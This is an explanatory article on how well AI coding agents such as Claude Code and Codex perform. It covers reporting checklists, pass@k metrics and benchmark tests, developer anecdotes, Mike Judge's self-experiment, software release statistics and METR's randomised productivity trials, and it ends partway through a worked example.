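# How well do AI coding agents work, and on which tasks? Anecdotes, task categories and benchmarks

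## What a claim that a coding agent works must specify

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out programming tasks in an existing body of code. A person describes the task in ordinary language, and the agent searches the files, edits them, runs commands and reacts to the results, sometimes over dozens of steps, before returning a change. Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI) and Cursor are among the best known. Earlier AI coding tools mostly suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed, whereas an agent works across the whole project and can run unattended.

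Suppose a developer makes a typical remark: "The agent now does most of my coding." It may well be true, but a listener can learn very little from it. "Most" could refer to lines of code, tasks or hours. A developer who builds small websites alone from scratch and throws many of them away within a month could say it honestly, and so could one who maintains a bank's payment system, writes a page of instructions for every change, reads every line the agent returns and rejects a third of the code. A manager deciding whether to buy the tool for her team would draw different lessons from these two developers, but she can't tell from the remark which one is speaking, or whether either works faster than before.

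### What happens in one run

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model inside a harness. The model is the part that an AI company trains, and it takes in text and produces text. On its own, it answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls and no way to act, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the text that the model receives, carries out the actions that the model's output calls for, and ends the run. Product names can blur the difference. Claude Code is a harness and Claude Fable 5 is a model, as *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of UT Austin course slides, points out. Some people call the harness a "scaffold", while others use that word for the instructions and tool descriptions that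 the model works from. It is convenient to use "harness" in the broad sense, for everything in the agent except the model.

The two parts work in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. The harness combines the user's instruction with its own standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the whole text to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints a file's contents. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the text and sends everything back. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model returns a message without a tool call.

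The text grows with every round, and a model can take in only a limited amount at once (its context window). When the window fills up, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the session can get lost when this happens. So the same model may lose a requirement in one harness but not in another.

Suppose a program crashes whenever someone searches with an empty search box. A user reports this as an issue (an entry in the project's public list of problems and requests), and a developer assigns it to an agent. The agent first looks through the repository (the project's files and their history) for the code that handles searches. It runs the existing tests, reads the error output, opens the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. If something still fails, it repeats these steps.

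On GitHub, the website where many software projects keep their code, the agent works on a branch, a separate line of development that leaves the main version untouched. It hands over its work as a pull request, a proposal to change the code that shows every line to be added or removed. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, GitHub's own agent opens a draft pull request at the start, adds its edits as it goes and requests a human review at the end. The reviewer is often a maintainer, someone with the authority to accept changes into the project, who can merge the pull request, ask for changes or close it.

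The run itself ends much earlier, when the model outputs something like "I fixed the crash," which is weak evidence that it did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the record of a run from its outcome. In its example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. For code, the evidence to check is the changed lines and the test output.

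### Seven things to state

Scientists who study these tools have a long list of things to disclose. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, require the exact version of the model or tool, its settings, the date, the prompts and a description of any project files that steer the agent. They also recommend repeated runs and a baseline for comparison. Nobody expects all that of a forum post. But a claim that someone else could check needs at least these items:

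- The kind of task. Without it, success at updating documentation can pass for success at redesigning a database.
- The codebase, meaning its size, age, language and existing tests. Without it, a new 300-line script looks the same as a million-line program where one edit can break something far away.
- The person. Without this, a result that depended on an expert's instructions looks like something a beginner could repeat.
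- The model, the harness and their settings. Without them, nobody can repeat the result or tell which part deserves the credit.
- The number of attempts, including failures. Without it, one success in ten looks like ten in ten.
- The standard of success. Without it, "it works" covers everything from "the program started" to "it has run for a year without a fault".
- The comparison: no AI, another agent, or an earlier version of the same one. Without it, "done in twenty minutes" is neither fast nor slow.

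Several of these are less simple than they look.

A claim that a coding agent works must specify the kind of task. One can group tasks by purpose, by how long a skilled person would need, or by features of the code, such as the number of files a change touches. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* groups them by purpose when it lists bug fixes, small new features, test coverage, documentation and technical debt (old shortcuts in the code that need cleaning up). One grouping doesn't determine another, since a bug fix may take five minutes or a week.

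An agent's success rate also depends on who picks the tasks. GitHub's page suggests giving the agent straightforward issues from the backlog, which leaves people more time for complex or creative work. A developer who follows this sensible advice will see a high success rate partly because she kept the hard tasks for herself. The same page gives a hard limit of 59 minutes per session, so some long tasks will fail there even if the model could have completed them with more time.

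Model and harness are the item that published scores most often get wrong. Vats and Golev (2026) observe in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* that public leaderboards typically rank agents by model name and give little information about the harness. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) object in *Position* to entries of the form "Model M, 65%" because anyone who compares two such numbers is comparing two whole systems. According to Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, people read a single score in three ways: as a fact about the model, as a sign of the field's progress, and as a fact about the agent a buyer would use. They argue that only the last reading is well defined, because the model and harness produced the score together.

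Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card", a disclosure sheet that covers the tools, step and time limits, context handling, retry rules, built-in checks and the points where a human must approve. They also make the stronger claim that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among comparable top models. That is an empirical question, but the card is useful even if the harness has only a small effect, because readers can't judge the size of that effect without knowing which harness was used.

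For an individual developer, it would be enough to report the product and its version, the model, the date, any file of project instructions, and how much the agent could do without asking. Permissions matter because "the agent did it" can mean different amounts of human supervision. According to Anthropic, the person approves file edits and shell commands in Claude Code's manual mode, while in auto mode a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. The date matters because commercial models can change while their version names stay the same, as Baltes and colleagues note.

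Attempts need counting because the same agent can solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday with nothing changed. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of tasks that an agent solves on a single attempt, often as an average over several independent attempts. Two relatives are easy to confuse with it. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. Suppose an agent has a 75% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Over three attempts:

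- at least one success: 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%
- three successes out of three: 0.75³ ≈ 42%

A vendor could truthfully advertise a success rate of 98%, 75% or 42% for this agent. The 98% figure is useful only if someone can identify the good attempt, and reading three proposed changes takes time. A developer who reruns an agent until the result looks right, and then tells her colleagues that it worked, is reporting pass@k without saying how many attempts she made.

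### What counts as success

Most published scores come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so people can compare different systems on the same work. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains a common way to build one. The builders take a resolved issue from a real project, along with the pull request that fixed it. They restore the code to its state before the fix and give the agent the text of the issue. They keep the tests from the original pull request hidden so that the agent can't simply write code to fit them. To score the agent's change, the benchmark software runs tests that failed before the original fix, which must now pass, and tests that passed both before and after it, which must still pass.

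Hidden tests can reject correct solutions and accept incorrect ones. OpenAI's article gives an example of the first problem from scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library. A user had reported that a setting called "copy" had no effect. The hidden test checked for a warning that the setting was obsolete, in the exact wording that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't see. An agent could make the setting work, which is a reasonable reading of the issue, and still fail the test.

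The opposite error is at least as important in practice. Gorinova and colleagues point out that an agent can pass every test and still leave the codebase worse, in ways a reviewer would reject on sight. Tests check behaviour, but they can't show whether the new code duplicates existing code or ignores the project's conventions. Gorinova and colleagues therefore treat tests as the fastest and narrowest kind of feedback, followed by review and then by signs such as fault reports and reverted changes, which take days or weeks to arrive and are hard to trace to a single change.

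### Three questions about one task

People who argue about whether coding agents work are often answering different questions: whether the agent can finish the task alone, whether its work is good enough to keep, or whether it makes a person faster.

In the search box example, suppose the agent's change passes every test, including the hidden ones, so the agent can finish the task alone. The maintainer opens the pull request and finds that the agent has fixed the crash by adding a second copy of the search routine, with an extra check at the top, and leaving the original beside it. Every future change to searching would have to be made in both copies, so she rejects the work as not good enough to keep. She has spent five minutes on the instruction and fifteen on the review, and she spends another ten writing the fix herself. Because she has known this code for years, she would have needed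 only those last ten minutes without the agent, so using it tripled the time she spent.

The answers can be the opposite for another person. A newcomer to the project gives an agent a harder bug. The agent's change fails the tests and none of it is usable, but the session log shows which file contains the fault. Finding that file would have taken the newcomer all afternoon. With the log, the whole job takes half an hour, so the agent saves hours even though it failed to fix the bug.

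The question about speed is the hardest of the three, because it depends on how long the same person would have taken to do the same task without the agent, which was never observed. It also depends on whether to count time when the agent works alone, such as forty minutes during which the developer answers email. Some tasks have no time to compare with, because the team would never have started them without the agent. GitHub's page recommends its agent for such tasks, including adding more logging. A team that follows this advice gets more done, but doesn't necessarily do any single task faster.

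Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. A benchmark score is evidence of whether an agent can finish a task alone. A maintainer's decision to merge is evidence of whether the work is worth keeping, although a busy maintainer may merge code that a careful one would reject. Measuring speed requires comparing similar work done with and without AI. The developer who says that the agent does most of her coding has, at best, partly answered the question about quality, by implying that she keeps much of what it writes.

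## Personal reports: what developers say online and what they leave out

In early 2025, a user of an online forum about AI asked how much language models were helping programmers. AI coding tools had been around for about two years, and some developers said the tools had made them five or ten times as productive. The poster couldn't see the extra output. They asked for projects that wouldn't exist without AI, or that had appeared suspiciously fast, and guessed that the true gain was more like 10–30%.

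The answers varied widely. One developer reported an overall gain of about 5%, another 20–50%, and a third said that Claude Code had more than doubled their speed. Roughly a dozen replies gave at least a rough figure, and most of those also named a kind of task. One person estimated a gain of five times or more when writing tests in Go. A Google employee recalled that a few small changes in languages they didn't know well had gone five to ten times faster.

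The replies lacked a measured comparison. One developer had built a 14,000-line Python project in about three days, and guessed it would have taken "at least a week, and probably a month" without AI. Depending on which figure is right, AI made the developer either twice as fast or at least seven times as fast.

Some of the disagreement disappears once you ask how much of the job each figure covers. If a tool makes a share *p* of someone's work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is:

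1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

One developer in the thread spent about 10% of their time on mock-ups of user interfaces, and made them about five times faster with AI. They saved no time, because they spent as long on mock-ups as before and made them more detailed, but they thought the products were better for it. If they had made the same mock-ups as before, they would have worked about 9% faster overall, since 1 / (0.9 + 0.02) is about 1.09. "Five times faster" and "about 9% faster" could then both accurately describe the same week. For the whole job to go five times faster, the tool would have to eliminate 80% of the working time.

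By January 2026, the argument had moved on to agents. In an *Ask HN* post, terabytest asked readers of the programmers' forum Hacker News for evidence "beyond hype" that agentic coding does more good than harm. Unusually, terabytest also set a standard. The agent must create more value than technical debt, and the code must be sound enough for the person responsible for the architecture to approve it.

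Much of the early discussion was about other topics, such as who was being paid to praise AI and whether programming was still fun. One task that came up repeatedly was CRUD (building screens that create, read, update and delete records in a database), but people disagreed about how well agents did it. One found it a joy to hand over, while another said they would never want to maintain the agent's CRUD code unless the app already had conventions for it to copy.

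Another commenter retold a story that had alarmed many people on Twitter. A principal engineer at Google had posted that Claude Code did in an hour what her team couldn't do in a year. Two days later she added that the team had built several versions during that year, each with its own trade-offs. The AI had received what they learned and produced a "toy" version. The team had spent the year finding out what to build, so the hour and the year don't measure the same work.

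### Two reports against the list

The Hacker News thread contains a good example of each kind of report. One commenter, closewith, claimed to be making a lot of money from software largely written by AI. Another, terabytest, described spending a weekend trying to build an app with Codex and giving up. Here is how the two reports compare on the seven items that a checkable claim needs.

| Item | closewith (a success) | terabytest (a failure) |
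|---|---|---|
| Kind of task | Not stated | A new iPhone app that reminds people to feed their pets |
| Codebase | Not stated | Started from nothing, with Apple's SwiftUI toolkit; final size not stated |
| Person | Works for a company in a niche market | Has other codebases and cares about architecture; experience with iPhone apps not stated |
| Model, harness, settings | Mentions Claude Code | Codex, with an account of the steps but no model or version |
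| Attempts | Not stated | One project, one weekend |
| Standard of success | Revenue | More value than technical debt, and code an architect would approve |
| Comparison | Plans for one to two years took months | None |

terabytest's report is far more useful. The agent first proposed an architecture, and the two then wrote a specification together. The first version was surprisingly good, with some bugs. After that, fixing one bug tended to introduce another, and writing down new rules for the agent didn't help. Anyone could give the same app to a current agent and see whether it gets stuck at the same point.

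Still, the report doesn't establish that the agent was slower than working by hand, because we don't know how long the app would have taken terabytest alone. closewith's report does include a comparison, but only with a plan, which is an estimate. Nobody outside the company could check any of closewith's report because, as closewith explained, the company never mentions AI in public to avoid attracting competitors.

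### Mike Judge's coin flips

Unlike most people in these threads, Mike Judge collected data for a comparison. In *Where's the Shovelware?* (Judge, 2025), he describes himself as an early fan of AI coding who had recently told someone that it made him about 25% faster. He began to doubt that impression after reading a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which developers felt faster with AI but were actually slower.

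So Judge tested himself for six weeks. For each task, he estimated how long it would take by hand, then flipped a coin to decide whether to use AI. He recorded when he started and finished, and compared the time taken with his estimate.

The coin flip stopped him from giving AI only the tasks that suit it, and because he made the estimate before the flip, knowing which tool he would use couldn't influence it. But he was a single developer, he knew which tasks had AI help, and he already had a theory by then.

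The AI tasks were slower by a median of 21%. But Judge says this wasn't statistically significant, and that he would have needed another four months of data to learn whether AI was speeding him up or slowing him down. He did think he could rule out a doubling of his speed, since an effect that large would have shown up already.

That inference is reasonable, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose each group has 20 tasks, and actual times typically differ from the estimates by a factor of two in either direction. On a logarithmic scale the spread is about 0.7, so the uncertainty (standard error) of the difference between the groups is 0.7 × √(2/20) ≈ 0.22. A doubling of speed is a difference of 0.69, about three times the uncertainty, and would be hard to miss. A 21% slowdown is a difference of only 0.19, less than the uncertainty, and he would need more than 100 tasks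 in each group to detect it reliably.

So the 21% by itself is very weak evidence that AI slows anyone down, but it is better evidence that AI did not double one developer's speed with the tools of mid-2025.

### The missing software, and what happened next

Judge's second argument got more attention. He argued that if so many developers had become so productive, there should be a flood of new apps, games and websites, including plenty of shovelware (low-quality software made in bulk). He collected charts of new releases, found them "flat at best", and concluded that nobody was shipping more than before. He also advised developers who found the tools clunky to trust their gut, which is odd advice because his essay begins with developers misjudging their own speed.

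The argument holds only if enough developers use the tools, the time they save goes into new software, they publish it, and the charts are recent enough to show it. Searls (2025) disputes the last condition in *I've got your shovelware right here*. Much of Judge's data stopped around March or April 2025, which Searls says is exactly when the tools became good.

Searls was right that the timing mattered. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, according to data from the research firm Sensor Tower reported by The Information. It then rose by 30% in 2025, to nearly 600,000. Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) gives a slightly lower count of 557,000, up 24%. Developers added almost 560,000 apps in the first half of 2026, according to Sensor Tower data reported by TechSpot (2026). At that pace, the total for the year would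 be around 1.1 million, close to the record that Appfigures gives for 2016.

Other counts moved in the same direction. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) tracked new packages, which are reusable code that programmers publish for others. It split the record at the release of ChatGPT and at February 2025, when Anthropic previewed Claude Code.

| Average yearly growth in new packages | Before ChatGPT | Dec 2022 to Jan 2025 | Since Feb 2025 |
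|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI (Python) | 26% | 1% | 23% |
| crates.io (Rust) | 39% | 19% | 123% |

The middle column supports Judge, because growth slowed during the two years when chatbots and autocomplete were supposed to be transforming programming. The last column is evidence against him, though weaker evidence for Python, where growth has only returned to about its old rate.

Malo and colleagues found that new public repositories on GitHub increased by 67% over the previous twelve-month period. "Show HN" posts, in which Hacker News users present something they have made, averaged 3,846 a month over the latest year, against 823 in early 2022. In *The shovelware cometh*, Santo (2026) writes that he found Judge's question compelling in September 2025, but that by February the rise in Show HN posts had convinced him that the flood was starting. According to GitHub's annual report, as covered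 in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the site's pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March.

The software that Judge found missing has now arrived, but this doesn't show that developers are five times as productive, because the number of people making apps has also grown. GitHub gained 13.7 million developer accounts in the first quarter of 2026, according to Malo and colleagues, compared with an average of 5.9 million per quarter in 2023 and 2024. If someone who could never program before publishes an app, the number of apps rises even though no programmer has become faster. Malo and colleagues also warn that spam and changes in registry policies may explain part of the growth in packages.

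To separate the two, you need to follow individual developers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, did this with more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two produced afterwards. For agents that work alongside the developer, such as Claude Code, they found these increases some five to seven months after adoption:

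- lines of code changed: 741%
- commits (saved sets of changes): 109%
- pull requests: 65%
- releases: 20%

A developer could report writing eight times as much code while their manager sees only slightly more frequent releases. Demirer and colleagues explain the smaller increase in releases by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding when to release, so more code helps little if reviewers have no more time.

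This isn't an experiment, and people may adopt a new tool just when they are about to get busy. To estimate the effect of that timing, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular non-AI tool for packaging software. Docker adopters settled at about 23% more commits, so bias could account for some of the 109%, but probably not most of it.

Demirer and colleagues then looked at whether anyone uses the new software. In four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased, and a larger share of apps failed to attract even a modest audience. Either the additional apps are poor or people haven't found them yet, and we can't tell which from the data. Newer App Store figures in Mendes (2026), *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*, look similar, with downloads rising by 2% while the number of new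 apps doubled.

Counting apps also misses most programming, which never reaches an app store. According to FAUN.dev, 81.5% of contributions on GitHub in 2025 were to private repositories. If agents had made a bank's internal systems twice as easy to maintain, neither Judge's charts nor the later counts would show it.

### Why the kind of task goes unnamed

Judge asked about totals, but a developer deciding what to hand to an agent needs to know how well agents handle each kind of task. Online reports are least informative about this. There are several likely reasons, though the evidence for them is uneven.

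Most readers assume that people share successes more readily than failures. If failures go unreported, readers can't learn where the agents stop succeeding. There is some evidence of motives for this bias. One Hacker News user wrote that someone had offered them $200 to post about an agentic coding platform, and others pointed out that consultants and well-known engineers have a professional interest in not looking behind the times. But nobody in the thread had measured the imbalance, and there are counterexamples, such as the success that closewith's company hides and terabytest's account of a failure, which earned 454 points.

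Privacy is a better-supported explanation, given how much code sits in private repositories. It can explain why nobody can check a report, since an employee often can't show the code or describe the product. But it doesn't explain why developers leave out the task category, because they could say "database migrations" or "tests for old code" without giving anything away.

For that, the lack of agreed names for tasks is probably more important. GitHub lists suitable tasks for its agent by purpose. According to Slashdot's summary, developers interviewed by *MIT Technology Review* said AI was good at boilerplate (repetitive standard code), tests, bug fixes and explaining unfamiliar code. Hacker News users talk about CRUD (creating, reading, updating and deleting records). These lists overlap, but they mix the purpose of the work with how repetitive it is. The interviewed developers added that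 the tasks AI does well are a small part of an experienced engineer's work. Someone who defines "boilerplate" differently could disagree without either of them being wrong about AI.

Any list of what agents can't do also goes out of date, perhaps within months. One developer in the 2025 forum thread put their speed-up at 1.2 times with one Claude model, 1.5 times with the next, and over two times with the one after that in Claude Code. These are guesses, but Demirer and colleagues similarly found in their data that the effect of agents grew in the months after adoption, in step with major model launches. They think better models explain this more than practice does.

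The same kind of task can also go well in one project and badly in another. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) concludes that anyone who compares agents' results across repositories has to take the repository itself into account. The Hacker News user who disliked the agent's CRUD code also found that it did much better in apps with conventions it could copy. The developer's expertise matters as well, so a report that an agent works for bug fixes may be true only for that developer in that project.

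Vendors, meanwhile, have a reason to prefer one big number, which fits in a headline and is easier to remember than a table of task types. Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) quotes two executives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg predicted that AI might do half the development on one project within a year. Neither figure shows which kinds of work AI would do. Share of code is also a flattering measure, because Demirer and colleagues found the largest increase in lines of code and the smallest in releases. That doesn't show that anyone chose the measure to mislead.

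### Blaming the user

Developers who report a failure often hear that they should have written a specification, given the agent better rules, or used a different model. terabytest had already done the first two. Such replies are annoying because there is always something else to suggest. If people blame every failure on the user, no report could show that an agent doesn't work.

However, the people who say this have a point. Using an agent is a skill, and some people are better at it than others. A beginner's poor results don't show that agents don't work. A developer who tries an agent for one weekend learns something about how it works for new users, and a colleague with six months of practice might well get a different result.

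Developers can make their claims testable by describing the workflow before the attempt. No number of failures would disprove the claim that agents can build a small iPhone app. But if the claim is that they can do it when you write a two-page specification, ask for tests first and review each change, other people can follow those steps and report what happens. If most of them fail, the claim is wrong or the workflow depends on some skill that its author forgot to mention.

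### What anecdotes are good for

One success is enough to show that something is possible. The best recent example is the Craft suite, a set of 12 open-source applications that Malo and colleagues examined, which aim to replace products such as Photoshop, Word and AutoCAD. In 12 days of public development, the project grew to 2.6 million lines of code, and at least 61% of its commits credited an AI. Before this, one could reasonably have doubted that anyone could produce so much software so quickly. The project's own roadmaps list nine of the applications as "alpha" and three as "pre-alpha", with a median rating of 50% ready for real work. We can't infer a success rate from the suite, because Malo and colleagues picked it for being unusually fast and visible.

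Anecdotes can also suggest what to measure. In the 2025 forum thread, someone described an acquaintance who swore that AI had made him many times as productive, but whose colleagues had started to keep him out of their projects because they were spending so much time correcting his mistakes. One story like this proves very little, but it describes work that a study would miss if it timed only him. A better study would also record the hours his colleagues spend on reviews and repairs.

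Judge's experiment is worth copying for a similar reason. On his own, he needed six weeks plus another four months to learn whether AI slowed him down. Ten developers who pooled their records could collect that much data in under three weeks. If they also wrote down the kind of task before each coin flip, they could start to see which kinds AI helps with. This would take longer, because each kind of task needs enough coin flips of its own.

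## METR's randomised trials of developers

The trial that prompted Mike Judge's coin flips used much the same method with more people. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) followed 16 developers through 246 tasks and found that the tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them faster.

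That trial used tools from early 2025, so the 19% slowdown it found is out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer agents. Its estimates suggest a speed-up, but METR considers them unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

### The early-2025 trial, step by step

METR recruited people who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid $150 an hour, and each developer followed these steps:

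1. The developer lists real issues to work on, such as bug reports and feature requests, and splits up any that would take more than two hours.
2. For each issue, the developer forecasts how long it would take with AI and how long without.
3. A simulated coin flip decides whether the developer may use AI.
4. The developer does the work, usually while recording the screen. On AI tasks, any tool is fine, including none. On the others, generative AI is off limits but search engines aren't.
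5. The developer submits a pull request, makes any changes that the reviewer asks for, and reports the total time spent.

Most of them used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among Anthropic's best models at the time.

Because the developers defined each task before it was randomised, they couldn't make AI look good by splitting the same work into more tasks. Earlier field studies counted lines of code, commits or pull requests, which a tool can increase without anyone getting more done. Code review also helps, because sloppy changes go back to their author and the time spent fixing them counts towards the task's total.

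The tasks ranged from minutes to hours, so a simple comparison of averages would depend heavily on which group happened to get the long ones. Becker and colleagues therefore used the forecasts as a measure of difficulty. In outline, their model is:

log(time taken) = a + b × (1 with AI allowed, 0 without) + c × log(forecast time without AI) + error

The percentage change in time due to AI is then e^b − 1. In the raw averages, the AI tasks took 34% longer, but slightly harder tasks had landed in the AI group by chance. Correcting for this reduced the slowdown to 19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. AI may have barely slowed these developers, or slowed them by about twice the 19% estimate, but the data are hard to reconcile with a large speed-up.

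### Felt speed and measured speed

Everyone expected a large speed-up. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result. Here is what each group's figure means for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the figure | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks (24% less) | 76 minutes |
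| Developers' estimate after the study (20% less) | 80 minutes |
| Measured result (19% more) | 119 minutes |

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well, as their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they were wrong about how AI would affect those times, and many hours of using it barely changed their minds. One likely reason is that nobody sees how long the same task takes both with and without AI.

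The screen recordings suggest another reason the work may have felt quick, which is that the developers typed less when AI was allowed. METR's staff labelled what the developers were doing in 143 hours of video, at a resolution of about ten seconds. With AI allowed, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking the output and doing nothing visible.

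Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. They may have accepted slower work because it was easier. But others noticed no difference in effort, and Becker and colleagues list this explanation as unclear.

The developers were experienced, knew the code well and had just used the tool for weeks, yet their average estimate of its effect was off by 39 percentage points. A developer's statement that AI saves 20% of the time is therefore weak evidence even of whether it saves time or adds it, though some developers who feel faster may be right.

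### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations. They found some evidence for five, evidence against six, and nothing clear about the other nine. Most of this work involved splitting an already small sample, and they call it speculative.

Familiarity with the code is one of the five factors. In the second half of the study, developers rated beforehand how much experience they had with each type of task. AI slowed them down more on the types they knew best, and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. The developers' comments fit this pattern. One, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically on events such as commits) for the first time, thought AI had saved three hours. Another said of a specialised part of the code that there was "no way agent mode can do better than me".

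The projects' size and complexity probably contributed, as did knowledge the developers had never written down, such as which odd line of code had to stay to handle old data. The tools were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and all of them reported having to modify AI-generated code.

The fifth explanation is overconfidence in AI. The developers could ignore AI whenever they liked, so in theory it should never have slowed them down, but they kept using it because they thought it was helping.

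Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, although 93% had used chatbots such as ChatGPT. Inexperience with Cursor doesn't clearly explain the slowdown, because those who had used it before lost about as much time as those who hadn't, and the slowdown didn't shrink over the first 50 hours of use. The single developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor use was faster with AI. With only one such developer, we can't tell whether the skill takes a long time to learn, this person had grown rusty at working without AI, or the result was luck.

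Developers who noticed their tasks growing when they used AI lost less time than the others, which suggests that extra work doesn't explain the slowdown. Developers did write 47% more code relative to the forecast time on the AI tasks, but the difference isn't statistically significant, and longer code may not do more.

### One maintainer's month

One participant was the only active maintainer of a million-line project that imitates much of a web browser in JavaScript. The maintainer worked through 19 tasks over about a month of weekends, with AI allowed on nine.

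One of the nine tasks was to write a large number of tests. The estimate was one hour, but it took four hours and twenty minutes. The agent ignored conventions obvious from neighbouring files, added too many comments, and made up new things to test instead of reproducing the bug a user had reported. With a carefully refined prompt, it would write three or four good tests in a row before going wrong in some bizarre way, and the maintainer would have to start a new session.

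The models also did badly at writing code that follows web standards. They tended to rely on outdated versions of the standards from their training data, and one kept using a constant that the current standard doesn't contain. The maintainer had expected a model to translate the standards easily, because they are written almost like computer code.

Yet the maintainer often enjoyed the tasks with AI more, especially the repetitive ones, which became a game of getting the agent to do everything. Looking back, the maintainer didn't think using AI had been faster. On the tasks without AI, the only thing to do was write code in a familiar project.

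The maintainer did not treat the overruns as proof, since the estimates were wrong in both directions with and without AI. One infrastructure task done without AI took 90 minutes against an estimate of 60. The maintainer also doubted that inexperience was the main problem, because agent mode wasn't hard to learn. The maintainer thought the real mistake was watching a single agent, and that it would be better to write detailed descriptions of all nine tasks, run nine agents at once, and review one agent's work while the others were running.

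### What the 19% applies to

Becker and colleagues don't claim that AI slowed down most developers, even in early 2025. They say their result is compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. An earlier experiment found that people finished 56% faster with AI when they built a very basic web server from scratch and could see the tests. Models can learn from many examples of such servers online. Working on a decade-old project with a million lines of code and strict reviewers is very different, so both results can be right.

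The tools have also changed a great deal since the trial, when Claude Code was still a preview version and Cursor had only just made agent mode its default. About a year later, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described agents that completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, at least where progress is easy to check. The 19% is a good estimate for experts who worked on short tasks in large projects they knew well, with the tools of early 2025, but people still quote it as if it described AI coding in general.

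### The second trial

The trial that began in August 2025 was much larger, with 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The method was the same, but by then many open-source developers used agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reported the following changes in the time that tasks took.

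| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% more | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% less | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% less | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so neither group's result establishes a speed-up. The evidence for a change since the first trial is a little stronger. If we treat the first two estimates in the table as independent, the difference between them is about 2.3 times its standard error, which would be unusual if nothing had changed. However, the first estimate covers all 16 original developers, while the second covers only the ten who agreed to return, who may not be typical of the 16.

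METR believes developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

The most serious problem is that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Even a developer from the first trial felt torn when METR asked for help again, because they wanted to contribute but really liked using AI. The results therefore leave out the people who expect the most from AI.

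In surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers who did take part said they had not submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 hours alone.

The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. METR thinks the refusals were mainly due to what developers now expected from AI, but the lower pay probably also made it easier to turn down work they found tedious.

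METR considers the reported times unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. Some developers said they found it hard to report their time because they often worked on something else while an agent ran. Counting the waiting time would make AI look slower than it was, but leaving it out might miss the time lost in switching between tasks.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers tend to abandon the hardest tasks, the finished ones will make working without AI look faster than it is.

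METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true effect. That seems plausible for the time a given task takes, but time saved isn't the same as value. Some participants said agents had changed which tasks they attempted, and doing a task they would otherwise have skipped doesn't save time.

### What withheld tasks do to the result

An invented example shows how strong the effect of withholding tasks can be. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight are small and take 2 hours each without AI or 1.9 hours with it. The other two are large and take 20 hours each without AI or 2 hours with it.

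| | Without AI | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight small tasks | 16 hours | 15.2 hours | 5% |
| Two large tasks | 40 hours | 4 hours | 90% |
| All ten tasks | 56 hours | 19.2 hours | about 66% |

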